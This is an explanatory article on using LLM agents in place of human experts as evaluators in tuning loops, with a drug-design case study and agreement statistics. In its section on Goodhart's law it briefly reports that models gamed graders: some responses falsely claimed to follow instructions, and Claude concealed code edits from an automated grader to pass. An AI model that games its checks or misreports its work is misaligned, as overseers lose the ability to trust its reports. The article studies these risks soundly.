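# Replacing human experts with LLM agents as evaluators in model tuning loops

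## What does an expert do in a tuning loop, and what does an agent take over?

Developers seldom get good specialist work from a generative AI model at the first attempt, so they improve it through a tuning loop. They produce a batch of outputs, ask someone to judge them, change the model or its instructions, and repeat. The generator is the model or system whose outputs are judged, which might be crop advice, summaries of legal documents or candidate drug molecules. In specialist fields, the judge has traditionally been a human expert, such as an agronomist or a medicinal chemist.

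Since 2022, developers have increasingly handed this judging to large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. An LLM that judges outputs in the expert's place is an agent evaluator. The simplest kind, the LLM judge, takes an output and instructions and returns a score, a verdict or a preference. Others keep a memory of earlier rounds, run code, search for documents, or rewrite the criteria they apply. Replacing the expert makes the loop faster and cheaper, but it also removes the person who could tell whether an output was right without relying on a model.

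### One round of the loop

Suppose a university wants a chatbot that advises its lecturers on teaching. The chatbot answers a set of questions, such as how to draw quiet students into a seminar. An experienced teaching consultant reads the answers and comments that one is sensible, while another offers generic tips without asking how large the class is. These comments cannot adjust a model by themselves, so someone has to translate them into an objective, which is the function, rubric or instruction that the loop tries to satisfy. Here, they might add a criterion worth two points, "asks about class size before recommending an activity". The developers then retrain the chatbot to earn more points, or rewrite its prompt, and the consultant reads its answers to a new set of questions.

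For an objective in the form of a rubric, Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give the general formula:

r(x, y) = Σₖ wₖ · s(cₖ, x, y)

Here x is the question, y the answer, cₖ one criterion, s the score on that criterion and wₖ its weight. An answer that meets a three-point criterion but misses the two-point criterion about class size earns three points out of five.

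The formula separates two jobs that an expert often does at the same time: scoring outputs, which supplies the values of s, and changing what counts as good, which alters the list of criteria and their weights. An expert who scores an output wrongly misjudges one answer, but a mistake in the criteria misdirects every answer in every later round.

An agent can take over setting the criteria, scoring the outputs, or both. In drug design, *FRAGMENTA* (Suzuki et al., 2025) describes one mode in which chemists still review molecules while agents rewrite the objective, and another in which an agent replaces the chemist as well. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a study of coding agents, divides the work the other way, with human criteria and machine scoring. It used a rubric-based judge to help select training data and found that the judge did not need expert-level ability to improve the agents.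 Designing the rubrics remained difficult and largely manual, which suggests that scoring is the easier job to hand over, at least in software, where tests can also check the code.

### Forms of agent evaluator

*When AIs Judge AIs* (Yu, 2025) explains that an LLM judge can score one output at a time, pick the better of two, or work through a checklist. Tuning loops vary more in how they use the result.

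In reinforcement learning, the generator produces many outputs and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The judge's score can serve directly as the reward. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes how the Chinese model of that name was trained this way on tasks that have no checkable answer. The judge compares each response with a fixed reference response and returns its confidence that the new one is better. The developers also penalize length, because responses otherwise tend to grow during training.

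To produce AI preference labels, an LLM compares pairs of outputs, and developers use its choices to train a separate reward model or to update the generator directly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, expresses this as replacing the probability that a human prefers output y₁ to y₂ with the probability that an AI does. The rest of the procedure can stay the same, so a systematic difference between those two probabilities can pass into the trained model.

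A rubric grader checks an output against a list of criteria and adds up the weighted results. A person or another LLM may write the list. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), an LLM writes the rubric from a question and a reference answer. It sorts the criteria into essential points (omitting one invalidates the response), important points, optional extras and common pitfalls.

A prompt optimiser with a judge uses the judge's verdicts to guide edits to the prompt or to the harness, the software that surrounds the model and gives it tools. It does not change the model's weights. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) describes a closely related method that improves the rubrics and the harness together. The judge in this method must identify the offending step and quote the action word for word. It must not guess whether the whole run succeeded, because that guess could influence its verdict on a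 single step.

An agent can also imitate a particular specialist by drawing on that person's stored feedback, as the surrogate chemist in *FRAGMENTA* does. Such an agent relies only on past comments, which may not cover a new kind of output.

### From human preferences to AI feedback

The modern line of work starts in 2017, when Paul Christiano and colleagues trained systems on human preferences, a method now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compared pairs of outputs, a reward model learned to predict their choices, and the generator then trained against the reward model. Even here, people judged only some of the outputs. The reward model scored most of them, using a standard learned from people's choices.

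In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, the standard came from a short list of written principles. The model used them to criticise and revise its own answers, and AI-generated comparisons then replaced human labels for harmlessness. In 2023 Lee and colleagues went further with reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an off-the-shelf LLM labelled the pairs of responses. They reported parity with human labels on summarisation and dialogue, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). The same survey notes that the trained model's preferences then trace back to whatever did the labelling rather than to a sample of people. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) cites Lee and colleagues' finding that RLAIF also worked when generator and evaluator came from the same starting model.

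By 2025 and 2026, AI feedback had become part of the main training process for large models. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot, describes a model that ranks its own responses on subjective tasks such as creative writing. Acting as a critic, the model compares responses in pairs against core rubrics for the assistant's values, prescriptive rubrics meant to prevent cheating, and rubrics that human annotators wrote for particular instructions. Moonshot keeps updating the critic with results from tasks that have checkable answers. Even so, the critic may weigh some of the rubrics against its own "internal priors", so it partly determines what counts as good.

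The following year, DeepSeek went further and dropped the conventional reward model, which needs extensive human annotation, for tasks that are hard to verify. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the model being trained also judges its own outputs against rubrics, and it is trained to judge as well as to answer. DeepSeek reports that this took only "a minimal set of diverse human annotations".

Other laboratories disclose less. In its public summary of Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic (2026) says that post-training aims to produce an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in the company's constitution, but does not say how much of the feedback came from humans and how much from AI. Any industry-wide percentage would therefore be a guess. The Kimi and DeepSeek reports do show that a model's judgement of its own work can be a regular source of reward in a large model's training, with people supplying some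 of the rubrics and a starting set of examples.

Research systems have also begun to automate the second job. In *AMARIS* (2026), an agent with memory creates, edits, merges, deletes and reweights criteria during training, but it cannot change a fixed set of anchor rubrics. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the model being trained writes its own training criteria. *Rubricon* (2026) offers one test of whether machine-written criteria work. It trained a nine-billion-parameter model on machine-written rubrics, then tested it on unseen health questions using rubrics written by experts. At every checkpoint, the model beat one trained with the strongest rival rubric generator. But the same LLM graded the answers in both training and the final test, and the experts did no scoring. If the model learned to exploit a quirk of that grader, this could also have raised its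 test scores.

### Why teams make the swap

Expert review is slow even outside a tuning loop. Six graduate students and three experienced reviewers spent roughly 800 hours producing reference verdicts for *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for judges of computer-using agents. Ten PhD-level annotators reviewed 12 reports for *DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark for research agents. The reports yielded 3,695 pairs of report and criterion, and the protocol calls for two independent labels on each pair, or about 7,400 judgements before any disagreements are resolved. An LLM judge evaluated 2,304 reports for $629, or about 27 cents each.

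A training loop needs far more verdicts than a benchmark does. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a small experiment in which an LLM scored responses against criteria that experts had curated. Each of the 50 training steps covered 32 prompts with eight responses each, or about 12,800 responses in all, and the LLM's scoring cost about $12 in total. At five minutes a response, a human expert would have needed more than 1,000 hours, and training would have paused at every step until the verdicts were ready.

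For *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues followed the development of a real teaching chatbot at an American university for 12 weeks in the summer of 2025. The first author joined the three developers, observed about 71 hours of their work, and interviewed developers and teaching experts.

Recording real consultations threatened the trust between consultants and lecturers, so the team built a simulated lecturer and had 18 experts type advice to it. The resulting dialogues, just over 130, were too few for training, so the team expanded them to 1,000 synthetic ones, which it did not have time to evaluate directly. An LLM judge had already rated the simulated lecturer's questions as good quality.

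For evaluation, the developers drafted criteria and ran three 90-minute workshops, each with two experts, to improve them. The experts made the wording more specific and found places where the judge's ratings differed from their own. Most of their edits were small because they could not change a criterion and see how the scores changed. Several found it hard to remember that they were assessing the criteria and not the chatbot. One expert, who had been giving the simulator "tips and tricks" from years of consulting, joked uneasily about helping to automate the job.

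The team then asked experts to rate the chatbot's answers, but this proved too tedious because an expert had to read a whole conversation, decide which criteria applied, give a rating and justify it. The developers took over the rating, reasoning that they had learned from the workshops how experts would apply the criteria. They then adjusted the LLM judge's prompt until its rankings came closer to the manual ones, though the technical lead still found that scores could change when someone added to the prompt. If nearly every answer scored perfectly on a criterion, the developers suspected that the criterion was unimportant and tried another. The team then used patterns in the scores to guide further fine-tuning and prompt changes.

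One university team can't represent the whole industry, and the observation ended before deployment. Still, the case shows that experts can lose influence without anyone deciding that their judgement is dispensable. The experts stopped doing the scoring because it was dull, and developers who wanted scores that distinguished two models took over some of their say in the criteria. A criterion that every answer satisfies doesn't help distinguish models, but it may still matter a great deal to a teacher.

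### Expert judgement, proxies and Goodhart's law

A piano pupil practises with an app that counts wrong notes. The pupil wants to play well, and the best available check on that is the opinion of a teacher who has heard the whole piece. The app's count is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for playing well. For the first weeks, the count and the teacher's opinion improve together, because fewer wrong notes make for better playing. Then the pupil discovers that a slow, flat performance scores full marks, and the playing gets worse while the count keeps improving.

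This is Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) lists "Goodharting" among the risks in training. In a tuning loop, the agent's score corresponds to the app, and expert judgement corresponds to the teacher. Expert judgement here means the verdict a qualified person gives on an output after proper review.

Experts disagree with one another. *OSReward* used three independent annotators for each item and sent their disagreements to senior reviewers, while *DRBench Pro* brought in a third annotator when the first two differed. Experts also make mistakes when they are tired or hurried. Their judgement is therefore an imperfect reference, and an agent that disagrees with it is not necessarily wrong. Experts and agents may still make different kinds of errors. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model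 Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) repeats a common description of human feedback as "high-noise, low-bias" and of AI feedback as the reverse. If that holds, a second or third human opinion cancels some of the error, but more verdicts from the same LLM mostly repeat its bias.

When an agent takes over the expert's work, the loop can drift from the expert's intent, either because the generator learns to maximize an imperfect score or because the agent gradually edits the criteria. Shan and Shao name "criterion drift" as a hazard of systems that update the rubrics and the generator together.

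The agent can also approve the generator's errors. Two models with similar training may have learned the same false claim about fertiliser or contract law, and the one acting as judge will then pass an answer that contains it. This risk is clearest when the same network both generates and judges the answers, as in Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4.

Finally, the evaluator can fail without anyone noticing, since the people who would have caught the failure no longer read the outputs. Moonshot added a separate check to Kimi K2's training for responses that falsely claim to have followed an instruction. Anthropic reports that in some training exercises Claude concealed code edits from the automated grader to pass.

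## What happened when an agent took a chemist's place in drug design?

Lead optimisation is the stage of drug discovery in which chemists take molecules that act on a disease-related protein and try to turn one into a usable medicine. The molecule must bind well, get into cells and be practical to make, and improving one of these properties often worsens another. Medicinal chemists settle these trade-offs partly by judgement. Suzuki and LaBarbera, with two colleagues at the University of Colorado, built *FRAGMENTA* to automate that judgement in stages. Their appendix includes the agents' notes and scoring code, so readers can follow what the agents did in each round.

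### The generator and the three modes

FRAGMENTA's generator cuts its training molecules into fragments and joins them to build new molecules. It chooses each next fragment using a table of how well each pair has worked together. An objective function scores every finished molecule, and the generator uses that score to update its record of the joins that produced it. The method works with very small training sets, but it will build whatever molecules the objective function rewards.

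The system can run in three modes, which differ in who does the expert's two jobs.

| Mode | Who reviews the molecules | Who rewrites the objective |
|---|---|---|
| Human-Human | Medicinal chemists | AI engineers |
| Human-Agent | Medicinal chemists | LLM agents |
| Agent-Agent | An LLM acting as a chemist | LLM agents |

Moving from Human-Human to Human-Agent removes the engineer. Only the move to Agent-Agent removes the chemist.

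### From a chemist's remark to code

Suppose a chemist says that several molecules in a batch would not enter cells easily. Four agents, all running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, handle the remark in turn. The first checks whether it is clear and specific, and whether it adds anything to the current objective. If the remark is too vague, a second agent asks a follow-up question, such as which part of the molecule causes the problem. A third summarizes the conversation in short entries in a knowledge base, under headings such as "constraints" and "preferences". The last agent writes a new Python function that gives each molecule a score between 0 and 1, and checks that the function still contains every stored constraint.

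Here the stored constraint might be to avoid charged molecules, since these cross cell membranes poorly. In code, it becomes a pattern that matches any atom written with a plus or minus charge, and every molecule that matches scores zero. The generator isn't given the chemist's reason and learns only that molecules with charged fragments score zero.

The LLM does not draw any molecules. RDKit, a standard chemistry library, runs the scoring function and computes the properties. Suzuki and LaBarbera call this separation their most critical safeguard against hallucination. It makes the calculations reliable, but a scoring rule can still be wrong. For example, the later objectives for one protein include a bonus for "spiro centres", where two rings share a single atom. The pattern in the code matches any atom that belongs to two rings, including the shared atoms in ordinary fused rings such as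 naphthalene, so RDKit applies the pattern correctly but also gives the bonus to molecules that have no spiro centre.

In Agent-Agent mode, another LLM agent acts as a surrogate chemist. It receives the molecules as SMILES strings (a notation that writes a chemical structure as a line of text) and comments on them using the knowledge base. The same four agents then process its comments, so its opinions can end up in the notes it reads next time. It has no three-dimensional structures and no access to recent literature, both of which human chemists routinely use.

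### The laboratory deployment

In January 2025, the team began using FRAGMENTA in an academic cancer laboratory, on an undisclosed protein. The generator started from 104 compounds with known activity against that protein. A postdoctoral chemist reviewed the top 100 candidates each week, and a professor gave strategic guidance. The collaboration lasted seven months and included six rounds of feedback.

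The team compared the modes by docking the top 100 molecules from each. Docking is a computer simulation that fits a molecule into a pocket of the protein and estimates how strongly it would bind. More negative scores mean stronger predicted binding, and the team counted scores below −6 as hits. Human-Human produced 7 hits, Human-Agent 13 and Agent-Agent 11.

Suzuki and LaBarbera conclude that the fully autonomous system outperformed the traditional human process. But Agent-Agent (11) differs from the human process (7) in both the engineer and the chemist. Only the chemist differs between Human-Agent (13) and Agent-Agent (11), and the human chemist did slightly better. Suzuki and LaBarbera suggest that Human-Agent did well because human engineers misread chemists' remarks when they translate them into code. This is plausible, and the chemists said that using the system felt like "talking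 to a colleague".

The counts are also small, and there is only one per mode. If Human-Human and Human-Agent were equally good, a gap at least as wide as 13 to 7 would still occur by chance about one time in four. The results include no docking count for the untuned generator, so they don't show how many hits tuning added in any mode.

Only one expert in the study, a medicinal chemist, judged the molecules without knowing which mode had produced them, and ranked the Human-Agent set "most promising". A human still reviewed molecules in that mode, so the result supports replacing the engineer with an agent more than it supports replacing the chemist.

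A single reviewer's judgment is weak evidence in this field because even specialists can find new molecules hard to judge. For *GEMS* (2026), a tool for designing sustainable chemicals, three environmental scientists compared candidates from an expert-steered run and a standard run. They slightly preferred the expert-steered ones but stressed how uncertain they were, since no experimental data existed for similar compounds. *MolecularCanvas* (2026), which lets users steer an LLM that designs molecules, had two medicinal chemists rate the final designs.

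The time savings are clearer. A Human-Human cycle took about two weeks, one for emails and meetings between the chemist and engineer and one for running the model. The agents cut the week of emails and meetings to minutes, and each full pass through the feedback chain cost about $0.10. Nearly all of the time saved comes from replacing the engineer. Replacing the chemist matters more when the generator is quick to train. In the team's later benchmark, training for all six rounds took a little over three hours, and at that speed most of the loop's time would go to waiting for a weekly human review.

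### The benchmark on three proteins

The team also tested the system on three public targets: FAK1, a kinase (an enzyme that switches other proteins on or off); CXCR4, a G-protein-coupled receptor (GPCR), which sits in the cell membrane and passes on signals from outside; and the mineralocorticoid receptor (MCR), a nuclear receptor that responds to hormones. Each target had between 113 and 185 known actives for training. In each run, the system generated 100 molecules per round for six rounds, and the team repeated every run with five different random seeds.

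The benchmark's ninety rounds of review were too many for real chemists, so an LLM played the expert from the beginning, in a condition called Surrogate-Expert-Agent. The Agent-Agent condition then continued with the knowledge base that the surrogate had built for the same protein and seed. The benchmark's agent therefore worked from another LLM's notes, whereas the laboratory system could learn from two real chemists before it replaced them.

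All runs began with the same objective:

score = 0.35 × QED + 0.25 × SA + 0.15 × Lipinski + 0.15 × novelty + 0.10 × diversity

QED is a general measure of how much a molecule resembles existing drugs. SA (synthetic accessibility) is how easy the molecule is to make, though this code estimates it only from the numbers of atoms and rings. The Lipinski term checks the molecule against a well-known rule of thumb about size and solubility. The formula doesn't include docking, but the team docked the molecules after each round and gave the surrogate a list ranked by docking score.

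For comparison, the team also ran two simple feedback rules without an LLM reviewer. The binary rule accepts or rejects molecules at a fixed score threshold, then rewards similarity to the accepted ones. The scalar rule does something similar with continuous scores. The table gives the percentage of molecules that docked below −6 in each run's best round, averaged over five seeds, with 95% confidence intervals.

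| Condition | FAK1 (kinase) | CXCR4 (GPCR) | MCR (nuclear receptor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate chemist | 33.6 ± 3.2 | 32.0 ± 2.3 | 24.8 ± 3.2 |
| Agent-Agent | 32.6 ± 4.4 | 34.0 ± 2.3 | 23.6 ± 3.2 |
| Binary rule | 37.4 ± 5.2 | 32.2 ± 3.3 | 25.6 ± 1.9 |
| Scalar rule | 35.8 ± 4.2 | 33.4 ± 3.2 | 23.8 ± 4.2 |
| Untuned generator | 27.8 ± 7.6 | 26.4 ± 5.3 | 18.0 ± 5.6 |

The table, in which every kind of feedback beats no feedback, favors the feedback methods because they had six rounds to choose from while the untuned generator had one. In the final-round results, which avoid this problem, the surrogate chemist beat the untuned generator by 4.4 percentage points on FAK1 (± 5.2), 2.0 on CXCR4 (± 5.6) and 0.4 on MCR (± 4.4). All three intervals include zero.

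The surrogate did no better against the simple rules. Only one of its six final-round comparisons with them has an interval that excludes zero, a lead of 3.4 points (± 2.4) over the scalar rule on FAK1, and one such result in six could easily be luck. Five seeds are too few to rule out a modest advantage, but the benchmark gives little evidence that using an LLM's detailed chemical commentary found more hits than using a fixed threshold.

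### How the nuclear-receptor run lost its hits

Suzuki and LaBarbera give a round-by-round history of one seed for MCR. Each row shows what the agents had changed in the objective before that round began.

| Round | Change to the objective | Hits per 100 | Best docking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None (starting formula) | 19 | −8.99 |
| 2 | Bans negatively charged oxygen and nitrogen; penalises thiophenes and esters | 20 | −9.86 |
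| 3 | Bans more reactive groups | 27 | −9.71 |
| 4 | Bans any formal charge; sets limits on weight and flatness; bans epoxides | 17 | −10.15 |
| 5 | Rewards phenols, sulfones and other favoured groups | 16 | −8.75 |
| 6 | Adds more rewards; limits flexibility and complexity | 14 | −8.56 |

The early edits did no visible harm, and hits rose to 27 after the agents banned several chemical groups that tend to react with unintended targets in the body. Before round 4, the agents extended their ban on negative charge to all formal charge, and hits dropped by ten. Adding rewards afterwards did not restore the hits, and by round 6 the best molecule docked less well than the best one in round 1.

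The new objective gave a score of zero to any charged molecule. Avoiding charge is sensible general advice for a drug that has to enter cells, but some of the known actives for MCR probably carried a charge. The surrogate's notes on MCR list several charged groups to avoid or neutralise, including carboxylates and pyridiniums, which suggests that the generator was producing them, and the generator assembles its molecules from pieces of the known actives. The filter's result also depends on how someone writes the molecule. A chemist can write the same acid with its proton attached, as a neutral molecule, or without it, as a charged one, and the filter rejects only the second version.

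The history does not prove that the charge ban caused the fall, because the same round included several other edits and the team does not report a run without the ban. Chance also plays a part. The drop from 27 to 14 is larger than chance would usually produce in batches of 100, but 27 was the highest of six values, and the drop from the initial 19 to 14 is well within normal variation.

The averages over five seeds show the same pattern, though. The MCR runs reached 24.8% hits in their best rounds. The final-round comparison with the untuned generator implies that they ended at about 18%, roughly where they would have been without feedback. By the same calculation, the hit rate for FAK1 fell by less than two percentage points.

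Some of the drop in hit rate may have been deliberate. The MCR knowledge base includes a rule to prefer neutral phenols to their charged form "even if the anion shows a better docking score". A human chemist might well agree, because a molecule that binds tightly but never enters the cell is useless as a drug. The falling hit rate therefore does not show that the surrogate's judgement was bad. To find out, the team would have needed a chemist to review the rejected molecules.

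Other entries are harder to defend. One entry in the knowledge base recommends replacing charged carboxylates with tetrazole, a small ring of carbon and nitrogen, and calls it "neutral". Another correctly lists tetrazole among acidic groups. A typical tetrazole is about as acidic as the carboxylic acid it replaces and is mostly charged in the blood. A medicinal chemist would probably have spotted the contradiction at once.

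The coding agent checks that each new objective preserves the constraints stored in the notes, so a bad constraint can persist once it is recorded. In the printed history, the agents never withdrew the MCR charge ban, even as hits continued to fall. LLMs can be slow to give up a chemical prior in other settings too. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), five LLMs favoured bulky aromatic amino acids when choosing protein variants, and often gave plausible chemical reasons. As evidence against this preference came in, they partly adapted but never fully abandoned it.

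The Agent-Agent runs on MCR started from these notes. Their best-round hit rate was 23.6%, compared with 24.8% for the surrogate that wrote the notes, so starting again with the notes did not help. A mistake in the objective can therefore carry over into later runs.

### Why the other two proteins fared differently

On FAK1, the agents also banned charge in the objectives for rounds 2 and 3. They dropped the blanket ban before round 4, which shows that the system could reverse itself. The number of hits stayed between 23 and 25 for the first four rounds and rose to 33 in round 5, after the agents had added rewards for more of the ring systems common in kinase inhibitors.

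Much of the FAK1 knowledge base is textbook kinase chemistry, such as which rings bind to the "hinge" of the protein's binding pocket. This material probably appears many times in an LLM's training data, so the inherited notes would have given the next agent little new information. This may be why Agent-Agent found about as many hits as the surrogate (32.6% against 33.6%).

The FAK1 code also shows how an objective can become muddled without an obvious failure. The round 6 version penalises unsubstituted phenols but also rewards phenols as a binding group. The combined weight on novelty and diversity fell from 25% in the starting formula to 10% by round 4, so the objective rewarded unfamiliar molecules less. These changes cannot be traced to particular notes, because the knowledge base for that seed was "empty or missing" and the appendix prints the knowledge base from another seed. The code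 files are labelled "Human-Agent", but the reviewer was an LLM.

The inherited notes seem to have been useful on only one target, CXCR4. For this target, the surrogate recorded that a positively charged nitrogen is essential because it bonds with an acidic part of the binding pocket. A blanket ban on charge would have ruled out this nitrogen. The notes also described a suitable design, with the charged nitrogen joined by a rigid link to one or two bulky, water-repelling groups.

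Agent-Agent runs that began with these notes had a hit rate of 34.0%, compared with 32.0% for the surrogate. That difference is within the margin of error, but the average best docking score improved from −9.07 to −9.98, and the confidence intervals do not overlap. Passing on knowledge about the particular protein seems to have helped, whereas general rules about drugs added little on FAK1 and may have hurt results on MCR. This is only a reasonable guess, because there was one protein of each type.

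### How close was the surrogate to a real chemist?

FRAGMENTA's main results count docking hits, and a docking score is itself a proxy. The surrogate's notes on FAK1 include a warning about this problem, describing "Franken-molecules" that a generator assembles from greasy fragments to score well in docking. The team intended its laboratory candidates for later in vitro testing, on real proteins or cells, but reports no such measurements. Nahal, Menke and colleagues (2024) note in *Human-in-the-loop active learning for goal-oriented molecule generation* that molecules with high predicted scores often turn out to be false positives in laboratory assays. In their system, chemists confirm or reject selected predictions and state how confident they are, and the model that predicts the property is retrained on their answers.

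Docking also cannot show whether the surrogate judges molecules as a chemist would. To measure that, researchers need to show both the same molecules and compare their choices. Suitable data already exist in *Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning* (2023), for which Choung, Vianello and colleagues asked 35 chemists at the drug company Novartis which of two molecules they would rather pursue. They collected more than 5,000 answers and used them to train a scoring model, MolSkill.

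The chemists agreed with one another only moderately, scoring 0.40 and 0.32 in two preliminary rounds on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. When the same chemist saw a pair again, consistency was about 0.6 on a similar scale. Given one preferred and one rejected molecule, MolSkill could identify the preferred one about 74% of the time. When Choung and colleagues used its score as an objective and let a generator push it beyond the range in the training data, some of the molecules became odd or chemically invalid.

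Mirza, Alampara and colleagues (2025), in *A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities*, tested leading LLMs of 2024 on 1,000 of the Novartis pairs. The models often matched the chemists' choices no better than random guessing would. Yet the best model correctly answered nearly twice as many questions about chemical knowledge and reasoning as the best human chemist in the study. Knowledge of chemistry evidently did not give the models a chemist's preferences. Newer models, including the one in FRAGMENTA, may do better, but Suzuki and LaBarbera report no comparable test of their surrogate.

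The Novartis chemists seem to share some of the surrogate's general dislikes, since free acids, phenols and permanently charged amines were among the fragments that MolSkill ranked worst. But Choung and colleagues had deliberately asked the chemists a vague question that named no target protein. Menke, Nahal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Metis* that a chemist's preferences can change a good deal from one project to the next. A chemist who dislikes charge in general might accept it for a protein such as CXCR4, where the surrogate's own notes list a positively charged nitrogen as essential.

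Metis is a program for collecting this more specific feedback. Chemists click on the atoms they like or dislike, and the program adds matching rewards and penalties to the project's existing scoring function. It also records the neighbouring atoms, because the marked atoms alone can be ambiguous. For example, a chemist who objects to a ketone, a carbon–oxygen double bond flanked by two other carbons, may mark only the double bond. The same bond occurs in amides, which are often desirable, so without the neighbouring atoms the program would penalise those too.

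Metis also handles permeability, the property behind the MCR charge bans, more cautiously than FRAGMENTA. Chemists can flag a molecule as unlikely to enter cells, but Metis only stores the comment and does not use it to steer the generator. Menke and colleagues explain that permeability is hard to predict from a structure, so they had no straightforward way to turn the comment into a score. FRAGMENTA's agents turned the same concern into a ban on charge and began training on it in the next round.

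## How closely do LLM judges agree with experts?

Researchers in medicine and law have often compared LLM judges' verdicts with those of experts, though Suzuki and LaBarbera did not compare their surrogate's verdicts with a chemist's. In recent medical studies, a typical LLM judge agrees with the expert about four times in five. Two experts often agree at about the same rate. But a judge that never flags a bad answer can also reach that rate if bad answers are rare.

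### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of outputs on which two raters give the same verdict. Suppose an agronomist reviews 100 answers from a farming chatbot and accepts 90, while an LLM judge accepts all 100. Their raw agreement is 90%, even though the judge accepted all ten answers the agronomist rejected.

Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

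κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if both raters kept their acceptance rates but gave verdicts at random. By chance, the agronomist and the judge would both accept 0.9 × 1.0 = 90% of the answers and both reject 0.1 × 0 = 0%. So pₑ is 0.9, the same as pₒ, and κ is 0. Perfect agreement gives a κ of 1, and agreement below chance gives a negative value.

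Suppose a second judge rejects ten answers, six of which the agronomist also rejected. Raw agreement rises only from 90% to 92%, but κ rises to 0.56. The false acceptance rate (the share of bad answers that the judge accepts) falls from 100% to 40%.

Kappa can mislead in the other direction when almost every output is good. In *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026), two groups of human raters gave identical scores 97.05% of the time on one measure of conversation quality, yet κ was −0.01. Nearly every conversation had earned full marks, so a few disagreements were enough to bring κ down to about zero. The sample had too few bad conversations to show whether the raters could recognise one, so the low κ doesn't mean they were careless.

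Krippendorff's alpha (α) works on the same principle but starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's α works with any number of raters and with missing labels, and it can treat nearby ratings on a scale as a smaller disagreement than distant ones. For the judge that accepts everything, α is about −0.05.

Rank correlation compares only the order in which two raters rank the items. Kendall's tau (τ) is the number of item pairs that the raters order the same way, minus the number they order differently, divided by the total number of pairs. Spearman's rho (ρ) also compares ranks. A judge that scores every answer two points higher than the expert still has a perfect rank correlation with the expert.

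A judge can do well on one measure of agreement and poorly on another. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 LLM judges, and 36 of them correlated strongly with human scores. Only 27 of those 36 also had a κ within or above the range that people reach with one another.

Researchers can also define agreement loosely. *MedCaseAgent* (2026) counted a clinician and an LLM as agreeing if their scores on a ten-point scale were within two points of each other, and found agreement in 23 to 26 of 30 pairs, depending on the criterion. Under that rule, two raters who picked whole numbers from 6 to 10 at random would agree 76% of the time, or in about 23 of 30 pairs. The weighted κ of 0.76 for clinical coherence is better evidence that the judge and the clinicians were responding to the same things.

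### An early test with dietitians and psychologists

Before 2024, most comparisons used general tasks and lay raters. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) recruited ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists. For each of 25 questions from their own field, each expert chose the better of two answers, one from GPT-4o and one from the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4 then judged the same pairs.

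GPT-4 agreed with the dietitians 64% of the time and with the psychologists 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The dietitians agreed with one another 75% of the time and the psychologists 72%. Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert in the field raised its agreement with each group by four percentage points.

The written explanations show where the judge and the experts disagreed. One psychologist called an answer "harmful" because it suggested a probable diagnosis from a couple of vague symptoms. GPT-4 often overlooked advice that the experts considered wrong or dangerous, and commented instead on how well an answer followed the instructions. It also tended to treat a more detailed answer as clearer, while the experts often preferred a short answer that would not overwhelm a client.

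Szymanski and colleagues suspected that models learn such preferences from the lay people who supply most human feedback. They gave the same pairs to ten lay users per field, who agreed more with the plain version of GPT-4 than with the version acting as an expert. This result fits their explanation but doesn't prove it. GPT-4 is also several generations old now.

### Medicine and law since 2025

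*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li et al., 2026) reviewed 134 medical studies published up to February 2026. Thirteen reported raw agreement with experts, which ranged from 66% to 96% with a median of 83%. Ten reported Cohen's κ, which ranged from 0.59 to 0.88 with a median of 0.78. Another set of 13 reported correlations, which ranged from 0.40 to 0.94 with a median of 0.69. GPT-4o was the most common judge, so these figures partly reflect models from 2024.

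The medians don't show how much agreement depends on the choice of reference. In one study that Li and colleagues cite, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. Experts also disagree with one another, which limits how much agreement can be expected of a judge. For *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians marked answers from five small models as correct or incorrect. Pairs of physicians agreed on 80% to 89% of answers on average, but κ was only 0.56 to 0.66. On that task, a judge with a κ of 0.6 would agree with physicians about as well as another physician would.

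Agreement also varies between criteria within a single study. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) examined replies to users who showed signs of psychosis. A majority vote of three LLMs had a κ of 0.74 with the human consensus, but κ was 0.97 on the criterion "No Referral" and 0.34 on "Embellishes". *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of medical second opinions, recommends checking a judge against physicians separately for each criterion. This matters particularly for rubric-based rewards, because the model being tuned can gain reward on the criterion that the judge grades least accurately.

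*SycoEval-EM* (2026) shows that LLM judges can agree closely with physicians overall but miss a whole category of response. Two physicians and a panel of three LLM judges labelled 95 simulated emergency-care conversations in which a patient pressed a model for treatment. On whether the model had given in, the panel's κ was 0.96 with one physician and 0.94 with the other. But the physicians labelled 5% and 11% of the conversations as "avoidance", a category the panel never used. The panel labelled 56% as appropriate refusals, compared with 49% and 44% for the physicians. These differences are close to the physicians' avoidance rates, which suggests that the judges were counting evasive replies as appropriate refusals.

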